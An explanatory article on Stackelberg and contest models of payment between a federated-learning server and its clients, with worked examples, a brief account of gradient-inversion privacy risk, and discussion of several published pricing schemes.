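# Stackelberg games between a server and its clients in federated learning

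## What is a Stackelberg game, and why does a server face one with its clients?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each owner (a client) trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a better model. It needs the clients' data and computing power, but supplying them is a burden on the clients. This relationship can be modeled as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player, the leader, commits to an action, and another player, the follower, sees the commitment and then chooses what suits it best. In federated learning, the server usually leads by announcing what it will pay, and the clients follow by deciding how much work to do.

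### One round of training

The standard procedure comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the technique its name and described an algorithm called federated averaging. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client makes one or more passes over its data. After every small batch of examples it moves the model's parameters a little way down the gradient, the slope of the error on that batch. It then returns the model it has arrived at, and the server takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

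new model = sum over clients k of (n_k / n) × (model from client k)

Here n_k is the number of examples client k holds, and n is the total across the clients in the average. Suppose two clients hold 300 and 100 examples, both start from a parameter value of 0.5, and they return 0.8 and 0.4. The new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Averaging the changes, +0.3 and −0.1, with the same weights and adding the result to 0.5 also gives 0.7, because both clients started from the same value. The server cannot see the data, so in the plain version of the algorithm it also relies on the clients to report how many examples they hold.

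The method became practical when McMahan and colleagues had each client compute more between uploads, because phones upload slowly, at perhaps 1 MB a second or less. In one of their tests, on handwritten digits scattered at random over 100 clients, training took 34 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one local pass per round, and 18 rounds with twenty. The server therefore waits through about half as many rounds, but the local work over all rounds rises from 34 passes to 360.

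McMahan and colleagues regarded that extra computing as essentially free, because each phone holds little data and has a fast processor, and they expected clients to volunteer only while charged, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi. Google still trains its Gboard keyboard under similar conditions. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports that one such run used 8.5 million devices in 3,000 rounds over 38 days. A newer system moves training to the server side and requires much less work from each phone. It gathered contributions from a larger share of the available phones, and interruptions rarely stopped an upload. A server needs a theory of payment only when taking part is more than a negligible burden for clients.

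### What a client spends

*Moss* (2025), a method for training across devices of unequal power, offers estimates of the time and energy clients spend when the work is not negligible. The estimates come from timing training on two phones and a smart television, then multiplying the time and energy per round by the number of rounds needed. Moss took three to five hours per device and used 7.2 kilojoules on average, about 11% of a full phone battery. The twelve older methods in the comparison averaged roughly ten to thirteen hours, and the highest energy use among them was 79.6 kilojoules, more than a full charge. Some of them also sent over a gigabyte per device. The tasks were small, with 200 training examples or fewer on each device.

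Electricity use also explains why theorists often model a client's cost as growing with the square of its effort, when effort means processor speed. A common formula, which appears for instance in *Pinching Antennas-Assisted Low-Latency Federated Learning Over Multi-User Wireless Networks* (2026), makes computing energy proportional to the amount of data times the square of the processor's speed, and adds the energy of the upload. The square comes from assuming that power grows with the cube of speed. At double speed, the processor draws eight times the power but finishes in half the time, so the same job takes four times the energy.

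Real processors do not follow the formula closely. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) checked it against measurements. On a workstation processor, tripling the speed raised the power draw from 5.57 to 28.21 watts, about fivefold, where the cube rule predicts a factor of 27. The energy for a given job would then rise by a factor of about 1.7 instead of nine. On two Android phones the rule's error reached 959%. A squared cost is a reasonable way to express that each further bit of effort costs more than the last, but it gives a poor estimate of a particular client's electricity costs.

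Privacy is harder to price. Clients keep their raw data, but a server can sometimes reconstruct the data from the updates they send. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single round, without modifying the network. Their method needs a network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the image exactly. Subtracting that image's contribution from the gradients may leave another neuron with only one remaining image, which can be recovered the same way, and the process repeats through the batch.

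Other networks look safer. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that adjust a guessed image until it would produce the observed update. They judged reconstruction improbable for modern image models, even when a client trains on one image at a time. The results are compatible because the attacks and networks differ, but a prospective client may not be able to assess the technical details that determine its risk. Valadi and colleagues also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the clients' model weights might expose patient information, though it considered such attacks difficult. The pilot went no further, so the risk of an attack can discourage participation even if no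 attack occurs.

The client gets a less definite benefit in return. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, point out that the benefits of a shared model arrive late, are uncertain and go to everyone who takes part, whereas each client must supply its own computing and take its own privacy risk. Clients with good data contribute more to the model than clients with poor data but receive the same one. A client can also free-ride, collecting the model or the reward without doing the work, most simply by sending back the model it has just received. The server wants an accurate model soon and at a low price. The client also benefits from accuracy but would rather other clients did the work.

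This kind of reluctance matters most when there are few clients. A phone is one among millions, and its owner may not notice that it took part, but a hospital does notice. The FeTS project on brain tumours, which was unusually large among the medical projects in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026), trained on 6,314 cases at 71 sites, or about 89 cases per site. Another project in the paper trained on 582 lung scans from six sites. At that scale, losing one client leaves a noticeable gap in the data.

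### Leaders and followers

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the leader-follower idea in 1934, in a book that appeared in English in 2011 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*. Economists of his time agreed on how markets with one seller or very many sellers work, but disagreed about markets in between, such as those with two. Stackelberg used the verb *sich richten* for what one of the two sellers does. The economist Wassily Leontief translated it as "to follow", which became the usual term, although the book's translators preferred the more literal "to orientate oneself".

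In a simple example, two firms sell the same good, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity on sale. If both choose their quantities at the same moment, each sells 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm, the leader, can commit first, its best choice is to sell 6. The follower's most profitable reply is 3, so the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. The leader gains only because it cannot change its quantity later. If it could, it would cut its quantity to 4.5 once the follower had settled on 3, and a follower that expected the cut would not have settled on 3.

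A player's payoff is what it gains minus what it spends, and its best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, such as the pair of 4s above, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player gains by deviating alone. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will respond optimally, and the follower's response, here 6 and 3. Backward induction finds this equilibrium by solving the last mover's choice for every situation it might face, then substituting the answer into the earlier mover's problem.

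### A server and one client

Suppose the server has a single client, whose effort e could be measured in hours of computing or thousands of examples. Each unit of effort is worth 8 to the server. The server announces a price p for each unit, and the client then chooses e, which costs the client e².

Backward induction starts with the client, whose payoff is pe − e². A small increase in effort earns p and costs 2e per unit, so the client adds effort until 2e equals p. Its best response to any price p the server sets is therefore e = p/2.

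The server can work this out too, so it substitutes p/2 for e in its payoff, 8e − pe, and gets (8 − p)p/2, or 4p − p²/2. This is largest at p = 4, where the slope, 4 − p, is zero. The server therefore offers 4, the client supplies 2 units, and the payoffs are 16 − 8 = 8 for the server and 8 − 4 = 4 for the client.

| Price per unit | Client's effort | Server's payoff | Client's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
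| 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

An effort of 4 would maximize the combined payoff of the server and the client, because the client's marginal cost there equals the marginal value to the server, which is 8. The combined payoff would be 32 − 16 = 16, compared with 12 in equilibrium. The server does not induce this effort because a higher price applies to every unit, including those it could have had for less. Raising the price from 4 to 6 brings in one more unit, worth 8, but increases the server's total payment from 8 to 18.

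A quarter of the possible gain is lost this way, more because of the form of the payment than the order of moves. A server that knew the client's cost could offer a lump sum of 17 for exactly 4 units and nothing for less. The client would accept, since the work costs it 16, and the server would keep 15. That offer depends heavily on the 16 being right, which is one reason to study the simpler price per unit.

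Backward induction also rules out empty threats. If the client declares that it will not work for less than 7 a unit and the server believes it, the server's best reply is to pay 7, because it then earns a margin of 1 on 3.5 units of effort and would earn nothing by offering less. These two plans are a Nash equilibrium, as neither side gains by changing its plan alone. But if the server offered 4 anyway, a client that carried out its threat would give up a payoff of 4. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if every player's plan remains its best choice at every point the game could reach, and this requirement excludes the threat. Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, credits von Stackelberg's model with anticipating subgame perfection by many years.

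### Why the server has to commit

Suppose the server in the example instead names its price after the client has done the work. The server then has an improvement worth 8e whatever it pays, so its best price is zero. The client anticipates this and does nothing, because any effort would leave it with a cost of e² and no income. Both payoffs fall to zero, which leaves the server 8 worse off despite the apparent freedom of setting its price later.

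The same thing happens if the two choose simultaneously. The only Nash equilibrium is then a price of zero and an effort of zero, because the server does better by paying nothing whatever positive effort the client makes. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya loosely describe a Stackelberg equilibrium as a state in which nobody benefits from deviating alone. That is true for the client, but the server would benefit a great deal from paying nothing for the 2 units it has already received. The equilibrium holds only because the server's commitment prevents it from doing so.

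A client that has no use for the model itself supplies no effort without payment. If the client also gained 1 from each unit of its own effort, through a better keyboard or diagnosis, it would supply half a unit unpaid. If its cost were also a tenth as high, it would supply 5 units. For this reason, owners of idle phones can be willing to take part, while the owner of an expensive dataset may not be.

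A written contract can bind a server where courts are available and the sums justify going to one. Reputation can also bind it, since training takes many rounds and a server that cheats in one may find no clients in the next. But if everybody knows which round is the last, the server has no reason to pay in it, the clients have no reason to work in it, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before. A phone that joins for only one round can't punish the server later, so it would have to learn from others that the server pays.

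Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe a third device, the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases payment automatically once its conditions are met. Their short example credits a client with a fixed reward for each update it submits. As long as the contract holds the money, the server cannot go back on its promise. But the contract checks only that nobody has submitted the same update before, so a client could earn the full reward by submitting a file of random numbers.

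### What the solution takes for granted

The answer of 4 and 2 depends on a few conditions, and a server that uses it when they don't hold can lose the entire gain.

The price can influence the client's effort only if the client sees it before choosing that effort and believes that the server will keep to it. The price must also depend on something the server can measure. The example simply assumes that the server can tell 2 units of effort from none.

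The server must know the client's payoff. In the example, if the true cost of effort were 2e², the client would halve its effort, but 4 would still be the server's best price. Overlooking a kind of cost does more harm. Suppose that taking part costs the client 5 in privacy risk, however much effort it makes. At a price of 4 it would gain 4 from the work and lose 5 by joining, so it stays away and the server gets nothing. A price just above 4.47 would bring the client in, with an effort of about 2.24 and a payoff to the server of almost 7.9, only slightly less than if there were no privacy risk.

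Finally, the server must be able to count on the client to choose the effort that maximises its payoff. Companies and software agents may come close to doing this, but people often do not. In bargaining experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or refuse, the behavioural economist Colin Camerer reports that people reject offers below a fifth of the total about half the time, although refusal leaves them with nothing. The client in the example gets a third of the joint gain, which most people would probably accept, but a server that offered a smaller share could not be sure of acceptance. Some clients may also have aims that the payoff pe − e² leaves out, such as damaging the model. Where many clients share one reward, each client's best response depends on what the others do, so the server has to predict a Nash equilibrium among its followers before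 choosing its own move.

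## How is the equilibrium found when the server pays each client a price per unit of effort?

The backward induction that gave a single client a price of 4 and an effort of 2 also works for many clients, but valuing their effort is harder. The single-client example set the value at 8 per unit. In real training, all the clients' work goes into one model, so the benefit of one client's effort depends on what the others do. Sarikaya and Ercetin (2019), in *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning*, value effort by the time it saves in each round. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, value it by how far it lowers the final model's loss, a measure of its error on the clients' data. Newer models, such as *FEDBUD* (2026), give clients more complicated choices but use the same backward induction.

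### Paying for speed

In Sarikaya and Ercetin's model, client i runs its processor at a speed of P_i cycles per second, and the server pays q_i per unit of speed. The client's work in one round takes c_i cycles. By the squared-speed rule its energy cost is κc_iP_i², where κ is a constant that depends on the chip, so its payoff is

q_i P_i − κ c_i P_i²

As in the one-client example, the client adds effort until its marginal cost, here 2κc_iP_i, equals the price, which gives its best response:

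P_i = q_i / (2κc_i)

If a client's most profitable speed is higher than its processor can reach, the client runs the processor at its maximum. Below that limit, the server pays the client q_i²/(2κc_i), half of which covers the energy cost and half is profit. A client's payoff does not depend on the other clients' speeds, so no client has to predict what the others will do.

The server waits for every client before it updates the model, so the slowest client determines how long the round takes. Sarikaya and Ercetin assume that each client's time follows an exponential distribution, in which most times are short and a few are very long. They state that the mean time is P_i/c_i, but then faster processors would take longer. P_i/c_i is the rate, the average number of tasks the client would finish per second, and the mean time is c_i/P_i. Their derivation uses the rate correctly.

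If a client's delay is exponential, its expected remaining time is the same however long it has already been working. Suppose K identical clients each take a mean time of m. The first to finish takes m/K on average. The other K − 1 are then in the same position as if they had just started, so the next takes a further m/(K − 1) on average, and so on down to the last client, which takes a further m. The expected length of the round is therefore m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), or m × H_K, where H_K is the K-th harmonic number. *Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race* (Dutta, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) also uses this result.

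The server minimises V times the expected length of the round plus its payments to the clients, where V is the money value of a second, and its payments cannot exceed a budget B. When V is large enough, it spends the whole budget. With κ and c equal to 1, a budget of 8 and one client, this requires a V of at least 32. If the clients are identical, the best plan is to offer them all the same price, so each receives B/K. Setting q²/(2κc) equal to B/K gives

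q = √(2Bκc/K)

At this price each client runs at a speed of √(B/(2κcK)), and the expected length of a round is

c√(2κc/B) × √K × H_K

The square root appears because the same budget buys less speed from each client when there are more clients, and the harmonic number appears because the server waits for the slowest client. The table shows both effects for κ = c = 1 and a budget of 8, the amount the server paid in the one-client example.

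| Clients | Price | Speed of each client | Mean time of one client | Expected length of a round | Compared with one client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.08 | 4.17 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.76 | 13.52 |

With sixteen clients, each runs at a quarter of the speed a single client would, and the slowest takes on average 3.38 times as long as a typical one.

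Sarikaya and Ercetin have no closed formula for the prices when clients differ, but a small case can be solved numerically. Suppose two clients share the budget of 8 and the second needs twice as many computing cycles. The best prices are about 2.1 for the first and 4.8 for the second, which receives 72% of the money, and the expected round time is 2.01. If the server had to offer both the same price, it could afford 3.27, and the expected round time would be 2.57. Two thirds of the budget would then go to the client with less work, which would usually finish first and wait for the other.

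### How many clients to hire

The time to reach a given accuracy is the length of a round multiplied by the number of rounds. *Tail-Latency-Aware Federated Learning with Pinching Antenna* (2026) proves that this also holds for expected values when round lengths are random, as long as clients' probabilities of taking part stay the same from round to round. *Optimization Trade-offs in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2026) gives cases where a plan that needs fewer rounds takes more time, so comparing methods by the number of rounds alone, as researchers often do, can be misleading.

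In Sarikaya and Ercetin's model, a second identical client makes each round √2 × 1.5 = 2.12 times as long, so hiring it saves time only if it cuts the number of rounds by more than half. Perazzone, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Device Scheduling for Federated Learning Using Lyapunov Optimization*, prove that in long training runs the number of rounds can be inversely proportional to the number of clients. Even at that rate, two to six clients would take longer than one. Seven would be slightly faster, and sixteen would save about 15% of the time.

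Averaging over more clients also cancels more of the random error that comes from computing gradients on small batches. Dutta and colleagues show that, with a fixed step size, the bound on the model's error has a part that shrinks by a constant factor every round and a floor that no number of rounds removes. The floor is inversely proportional to the number of clients. Suppose that the error starts at 1, the shrinking part loses 1% per round, the floor is 0.36 divided by the number of clients, and the server wants an error of 0.1. If the bound is exact, three clients never reach that target, because their floor is 0.12. Four clients need 449 rounds, five need about 348 and sixteen need about 252. In units of the time that a round with one client takes, the total times are about 1,870, 1,780 and 3,410. Five clients are fastest, and six take longer than four.

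In a simulation by Sarikaya and Ercetin, the total time to reach a target error followed this pattern at every budget, first falling and then rising as they added clients. They trained a single-layer classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and averaged 50 runs. The clients' tasks took between 500 and 1,500 cycles, and the computing times were drawn at random instead of measured. A stricter target raised the best number of clients, as it does in the calculation above, where a target of 0.05 raises it from five to nine.

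They also report that a larger budget raises the best number of clients, which does not follow from the formula. In the formula, quadrupling the budget halves the length of a round for any number of clients, so the number that minimizes total time stays the same. This is also true for unequal clients if the server spends its whole budget and can choose any prices. The best number would rise if the clients reached their maximum speed, because extra money could then buy more effort only from additional clients. Sarikaya and Ercetin do not state the maximum speed they simulated, so this may not be the explanation.

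The trade-off also exists when the delay has a different cause. Perazzone and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 100 simulated clients, drawing one, five or ten per round. The drawn clients computed at the same time but uploaded one after another. With moderately uneven data and clients drawn at random, training was fastest with one client per round when computing took less than about a second, with five when it took up to 46 seconds, and with ten beyond that. When computing is slow, a few more uploads add little to the length of a round.

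A server could shorten its rounds by ignoring the slowest clients. With sixteen identical clients, waiting only for the first twelve reduces the expected length of a round from 3.38 to 1.30 times one client's mean time. Dutta and colleagues defend this when data are well shuffled across clients, but federated data usually are not. If slow clients hold different data from fast ones, the model learns too little from the slow ones, and *Client Selection in Federated Learning with Data Heterogeneity and Network Latencies* (2025) points out that always choosing the fastest clients can lengthen training overall.

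### Paying clients to take part more often

Luo and colleagues want each client's data to influence the model in proportion to its amount, even though most clients will not join every round. In their game, client n chooses its probability q_n of joining each round, and the server pays P_n per unit of probability. Here q is the client's effort and P is the price, the reverse of the earlier notation.

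If the server averages whatever updates arrive, the frequent participants pull the model towards their own data. Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, prove that training then minimises the wrong quantity, a loss in which each client counts in proportion to how often it joins. The remedy is to divide each client's update by its probability of joining:

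new model = old model + sum over the clients that joined of (a_n / q_n) × (change from client n)

Here a_n is the client's share of all the examples. In the example with 300 and 100 examples, the clients changed a parameter of 0.5 by +0.3 and −0.1, and the weighted average gave 0.7. Suppose the larger client joins only half the time and the smaller one always joins. When both join, the formula gives 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.925. When the smaller joins alone, it gives 0.475. The average of the two is 0.7, the same as with full participation. Taking the weighted average of only the clients that joined would give 0.7 when both join and 0.4 when the smaller joins alone, or 0.55 on average.

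The correction makes the model right on average but leaves it noisy, since each round in the example misses 0.7 by 0.225. It also requires the server to know each client's probability of joining. In Luo and colleagues' game, the server calculates these probabilities from the clients' payoffs, so the bias returns if a client joins more or less often than calculated. Wang and Ji avoid the need for these probabilities by having each client estimate its own weight from the average number of rounds between its appearances. They cap each gap at a chosen limit, because one unusually long absence early on would otherwise give the client a huge weight.

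### A bound in place of the loss

The server cannot set prices by their effect on the final loss, because it learns that loss only by training the model. Luo and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that they can calculate beforehand. After R rounds,

expected loss − lowest possible loss ≤ (1/R) × [α × sum over n of (1 − q_n)(a_nG_n)²/q_n + β]

G_n bounds the typical size of client n's gradients, and α and β do not depend on participation. The β term is the error that would remain if every client joined every round. The sum is the error added by clients' absences, and it contains the same noise term, (1 − q)/q, as the example above. This term is 0 for a client that always joins, 1 for one that joins half the time and 9 for one that joins a tenth of the time. It grows without limit as q approaches zero, so the server must give every client some chance of joining to keep the bound finite.

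Luo and colleagues prove the bound for gradients of limited size and loss functions that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere. Dutta and colleagues call limited gradients a very restrictive assumption in this setting. The slope of a strongly convex function keeps growing with distance from its minimum, so the gradients stay limited only if the parameters never move far from it. Neural networks also do not have strongly convex losses. Perazzone and colleagues prove a bound that needs neither assumption and also use it as a stand-in for the unknown loss. In their bound, a client's absence has the same effect for every client with the same q, however unusual its data. A server using this bound would therefore offer equal prices to two clients with equal costs, whereas a server using Luo and colleagues' bound would offer more to the client with more data or larger gradients.

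Such bounds can also be far from what happens in training. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, found that the usual theory greatly overestimates the harm from differences between clients' data in many real tasks. The server only needs to know how the loss changes when a client joins more often, so an overestimate of the loss would not matter if it were the same at every level of participation. But if the theory exaggerates that change, the server will overpay for participation.

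### Choosing participation first and prices second

A client in Luo and colleagues' model gains from its payment and may also gain from the model. Its payoff is

P_n q_n − c_n q_n² + v_n × (improvement over the model it could train alone)

where c_n measures its cost of taking part and v_n is the money it would give for a loss one unit lower. The improvement depends on the final loss, so the client, like the server, uses the bound. It raises its participation until the price plus its own gain from a better model equals its marginal cost, which means that

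P_n = 2c_nq_n − v_n(α/R)(a_nG_n)²/q_n²

The bound is a sum of separate terms, one for each client, so again no client's best response depends on the others'. Solving the best-response equation for the participation level q_n requires the cubic formula, but calculating the price P_n from q_n is simple. The server therefore chooses the levels q_n that minimize the bound within the budget, then announces the prices that lead clients to choose those levels.

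The weight of client n in the bound is D_n = (α/R)(a_nG_n)². The server minimises the sum of D_n(1 − q_n)/q_n, and its payment to client n is P_nq_n = 2c_nq_n² − v_nD_n/q_n. Luo and colleagues treat this problem as non-convex, so they fix the clients' total cost, solve for the best participation levels at that cost, and repeat for many values of the total. This search is unnecessary if the problem is rewritten in terms of 1/q_n. The objective is then linear and each payment is convex, so any solution of the first-order conditions is a global optimum.

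Those conditions come from comparing what a little more participation achieves with what it costs. Raising q_n lowers the bound by D_n/q_n² per unit and raises the server's payment by 4c_nq_n + v_nD_n/q_n². At the optimum the ratio of the two is the same for every client whose participation is below its maximum, since otherwise the server could move money from one client to another and do better. Call that ratio λ. It is the multiplier on the budget, the amount by which one more unit of money lowers the bound. Rearranging gives

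4c_nq_n³/D_n + v_n = 1/λ

### Why the costlier client gets the higher price

Suppose first that no client cares about the model, so that every v_n is zero. The condition then makes q_n³ proportional to D_n/c_n, and the price is 2c_nq_n. A client whose c_n is eight times that of another with equally valuable data joins half as often, at four times the price, and receives twice as much money in total.

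With a budget of 3.84 and two clients with D = 1 and costs of 1 and 8, the server offers prices of 1.6 and 6.4 per unit, and the clients join with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. If the server had to offer both clients the same price, it could afford 3.2. The low-cost client would then join every round, though a price of 2 would have been enough for that, and the high-cost client would join a fifth of the time. The sum that measures the harm from absences would be 4 instead of 1.75.

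The server pays the higher-cost client a higher price because it needs both clients' data and already gets plenty of participation from the lower-cost client at a low price. The higher-cost client's rare, heavily weighted updates make the model noisy, so extra money improves the model more when spent on that client. The higher price only partly offsets the higher cost, so this client still joins less often.

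### When the client pays the server

A client that values the model would take part to some extent without payment, and the server can lower its price accordingly. To see how far, use the first-order condition to replace D_n/q_n² in the price formula by 4c_nq_n/(1/λ − v_n). The price becomes

P_n = 2c_nq_n × (1/λ − 3v_n) / (1/λ − v_n)

The denominator is always positive, because the first-order condition makes it equal to 4c_nq_n³/D_n. The price therefore has the same sign as 1/λ − 3v_n. It is positive when v_n is below 1/(3λ), zero when v_n equals 1/(3λ), and negative when v_n is above it, meaning that the client pays the server. This threshold matches the one Luo and colleagues derive.

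The server would have to add 1/λ to its budget to lower the bound by one unit, and the same reduction is worth v_n to client n. The server charges any client that values the reduction at more than a third of what it costs the server. The threshold is a third because the cost of taking part grows with the square of q_n. If the cost were c_nq_n³, the threshold would be a quarter.

For example, if three clients have D = 1 and c = 1 and the server has a budget of 0.61, then 1/λ is 3 and the threshold is 1.

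| Client's value for the model, v | Probability of joining | Price per unit | Payment from the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | −1.44 | −1.04 |

The third client would join with a probability of 0.91 if it neither paid nor received anything. The charge reduces this to 0.72, so the client that cares most about the model takes part least. The server accepts this lower participation because it can add the 1.04 it collects to its own 0.61 and pay the first client, which would otherwise not join. Without the charge, the server could pay the first client only enough to join with a probability of 0.55, and the sum that measures the harm from clients' absence would be 1.17 instead of 0.75.

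It is less clear that a client would agree to pay the server. Luo and colleagues let each client choose how often to join, but they do not check whether it would be better off leaving and training alone. Their bound on the loss becomes infinite if even one client never joins, so a client that values the model will pay to avoid that. In practice, a server can usually train a decent model without one of its forty clients, and the client's choice would then depend on whether it could get the model without joining.

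*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) adapts a scheme from the economics of public goods that refunds each client the cost of the data it contributes and charges it in proportion to what it gains from everybody's data. The payments sum to zero, so the server needs no budget. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, no client does worse by joining than by training alone, provided that no client's data harm another's model. The game differs from a Stackelberg game because the clients move together, proposing contributions and prices for one another, and the server only applies a rule to the proposals. But the result suggests that clients can be charged and still join voluntarily when the charge is tied to what each of them gains.

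### A test on 40 Raspberry Pis

Luo and colleagues tested their prices on 40 Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, connected by Wi-Fi to a laptop that acted as the server. They trained a simple classifier with a convex loss on three datasets, giving some clients far more examples than others. Clients' costs and how much they valued the model varied at random. Using the same budget, they compared their prices with a single price for all clients and with prices proportional to each client's number of examples, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives the time to reach a target accuracy.

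| Data | Luo and colleagues' prices | Prices by number of examples | One price for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 668 s | 759 s | 871 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 411 s | 1,096 s | 1,767 s |
| EMNIST (letters) | 1,412 s | 1,766 s | 2,645 s |

Luo and colleagues say in their introduction that the time saving on MNIST was 69% compared with a single price, but the times in the table give a saving of 77%. The saving was smaller on EMNIST (47%) and on the synthetic data (23%).

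Luo and colleagues used their model of the game to calculate how often each client would join under each pricing scheme, then ran the training with those probabilities. The result is good evidence that the participation levels chosen with the bound train a model faster than the alternatives, at least for the kind of loss that the bound assumes. But the test did not check whether the owners of real devices would choose those levels when offered the prices, and it assumed that the server knows each client's cost and how much each client values the trained model.

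Luo and colleagues report that the clients also gained, with a combined payoff on MNIST 77,975 higher than under a single price. But the budget was only 40, and the clients' combined cost would average about 800 even if all of them joined every round. Nearly the whole gain must therefore come from the value that clients place on a better model, which Luo and colleagues set at an average of 30,000 per unit of loss. Clients who cared only about money would have gained very little.

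Some clients in the experiment also faced negative prices, meaning they paid the server. On the synthetic data, no price was negative when Luo and colleagues set every client's value for the model to zero. Three of the 40 clients faced a negative price when the average value was 4,000, and five did when it was 80,000.

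## What happens when clients compete for a fixed reward?

The server can announce one sum for all the clients and divide it in proportion to the work each one does, instead of offering each client a price. It knows in advance what it will spend, but to choose the sum well, it has to predict how the clients will compete for it.

This design comes from phone sensing, in which an organisation uses the sensors in people's smartphones to map traffic, noise or mobile coverage. Most of these projects relied on volunteers, who gave up battery power and revealed where they had been. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones*, proposed a fixed reward that phone owners would share, with each choosing how long to take part. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, applied the same game to federated learning, where a client's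 effort is the number of examples it trains on. Later versions changed what counts as effort. In *Trading Data For Learning* (2020), a client chooses its privacy budget, which limits how much its updates can reveal about its data. In *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cao, Gao and Huang, 2025), clients hire workers to collect the data.

Client i's payoff is its share of the reward minus its cost:

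R × t_i / (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n) − κ_i t_i

Here R is the total reward (no longer the number of rounds), t_i is client i's effort, and κ_i is the cost of each unit of effort. The cost is proportional to effort rather than to its square, which is reasonable if a client runs its processor at a constant speed and chooses only how many examples to process.

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study people who spend money competing for political favours. The fraction can be either a contestant's share of the prize or its chance of winning all of it (Corchón, 2007, *The theory of contests*). The two interpretations give the same game if the contestants care only about their average winnings.

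### How much each client does

Suppose the other clients supply S units between them. One more unit of effort earns client i a further RS/(S + t_i)² and costs it κ_i. These are equal when

t_i = √(RS/κ_i) − S

This is the client's best response if it is positive, which requires κ_iS to be less than R. Otherwise the client does best to stay out.

Suppose three clients, with costs of 1, 2 and 4 per unit, compete for a reward of 9. If the first client expects the others to supply 1 unit, its best response is √9 − 1 = 2. A third unit would raise its share from two thirds to three quarters and its income from 6 to 6.75, a gain of 0.75 for a unit that costs 1. The gain is this small because each unit the client adds also lowers the pay for the units it already supplies. If the second client expects the others to supply 2 units, its best response is 1. If the third client expects the others to supply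 3 units, it supplies nothing, because it would earn less than 3 per unit and each unit costs it 4. Each client's expectation matches what the others supply, so these choices form a Nash equilibrium.

To find the equilibrium in general, let r be the pay per unit of effort, which is R divided by the total effort. A client with share s_i gains r(1 − s_i) from a little more effort, and setting this equal to κ_i gives

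s_i = 1 − κ_i/r

A client whose cost is r or more has a share of zero. The shares must add up to 1, which determines r. In the example, they add up to 1/2 at a rate of 2, to 1 at a rate of 3 and to 1.25 at a rate of 4. The sum rises with the rate, so it equals 1 at only one rate, and the game has only one equilibrium. In *Bitcoin*, Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) give this short proof for bitcoin miners, who spend money on computing power to win shares of a fixed reward. Yang and colleagues proved the same result with a longer argument. Uniqueness matters because with several equilibria the server could not tell which one its reward would produce.

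If n clients take part, adding up their shares gives

r = (sum of their costs) / (n − 1)

total effort = (n − 1)R / (sum of their costs)

In equilibrium, each client's payoff is R times the square of its share of the reward. If n identical clients each have cost κ per unit of effort, each exerts effort (n − 1)R/(n²κ), a standard formula in Corchón's survey. Their combined costs equal all but 1/n of the reward, so two clients together keep half of it and ten together keep a tenth.

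The game needs at least two clients. A single client would collect the whole reward for any effort above zero, so it could always gain by doing less. A server with only one client should therefore pay per unit of work or for a stated amount of work.

### Who takes part

A client takes part if its cost is below the rate r, but r itself depends on who takes part. Yang and colleagues solve this by sorting the clients by cost, starting with the two with the lowest costs, and adding the next one as long as its cost is below the rate that would result from including it. In the example, the first two clients give a rate of 3. Adding the third would make the rate 7/2 = 3.5, which is less than that client's cost of 4, so it stays out. Yang and colleagues' program did this for 1,000 phones in about half a millisecond.

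Cao and colleagues instead start with every client, apply the effort formula, remove any client for which it gives zero or less, and calculate again. Both procedures end with the same clients, because removing a client whose cost is above the rate lowers the rate further, so no client removed earlier would want to return.

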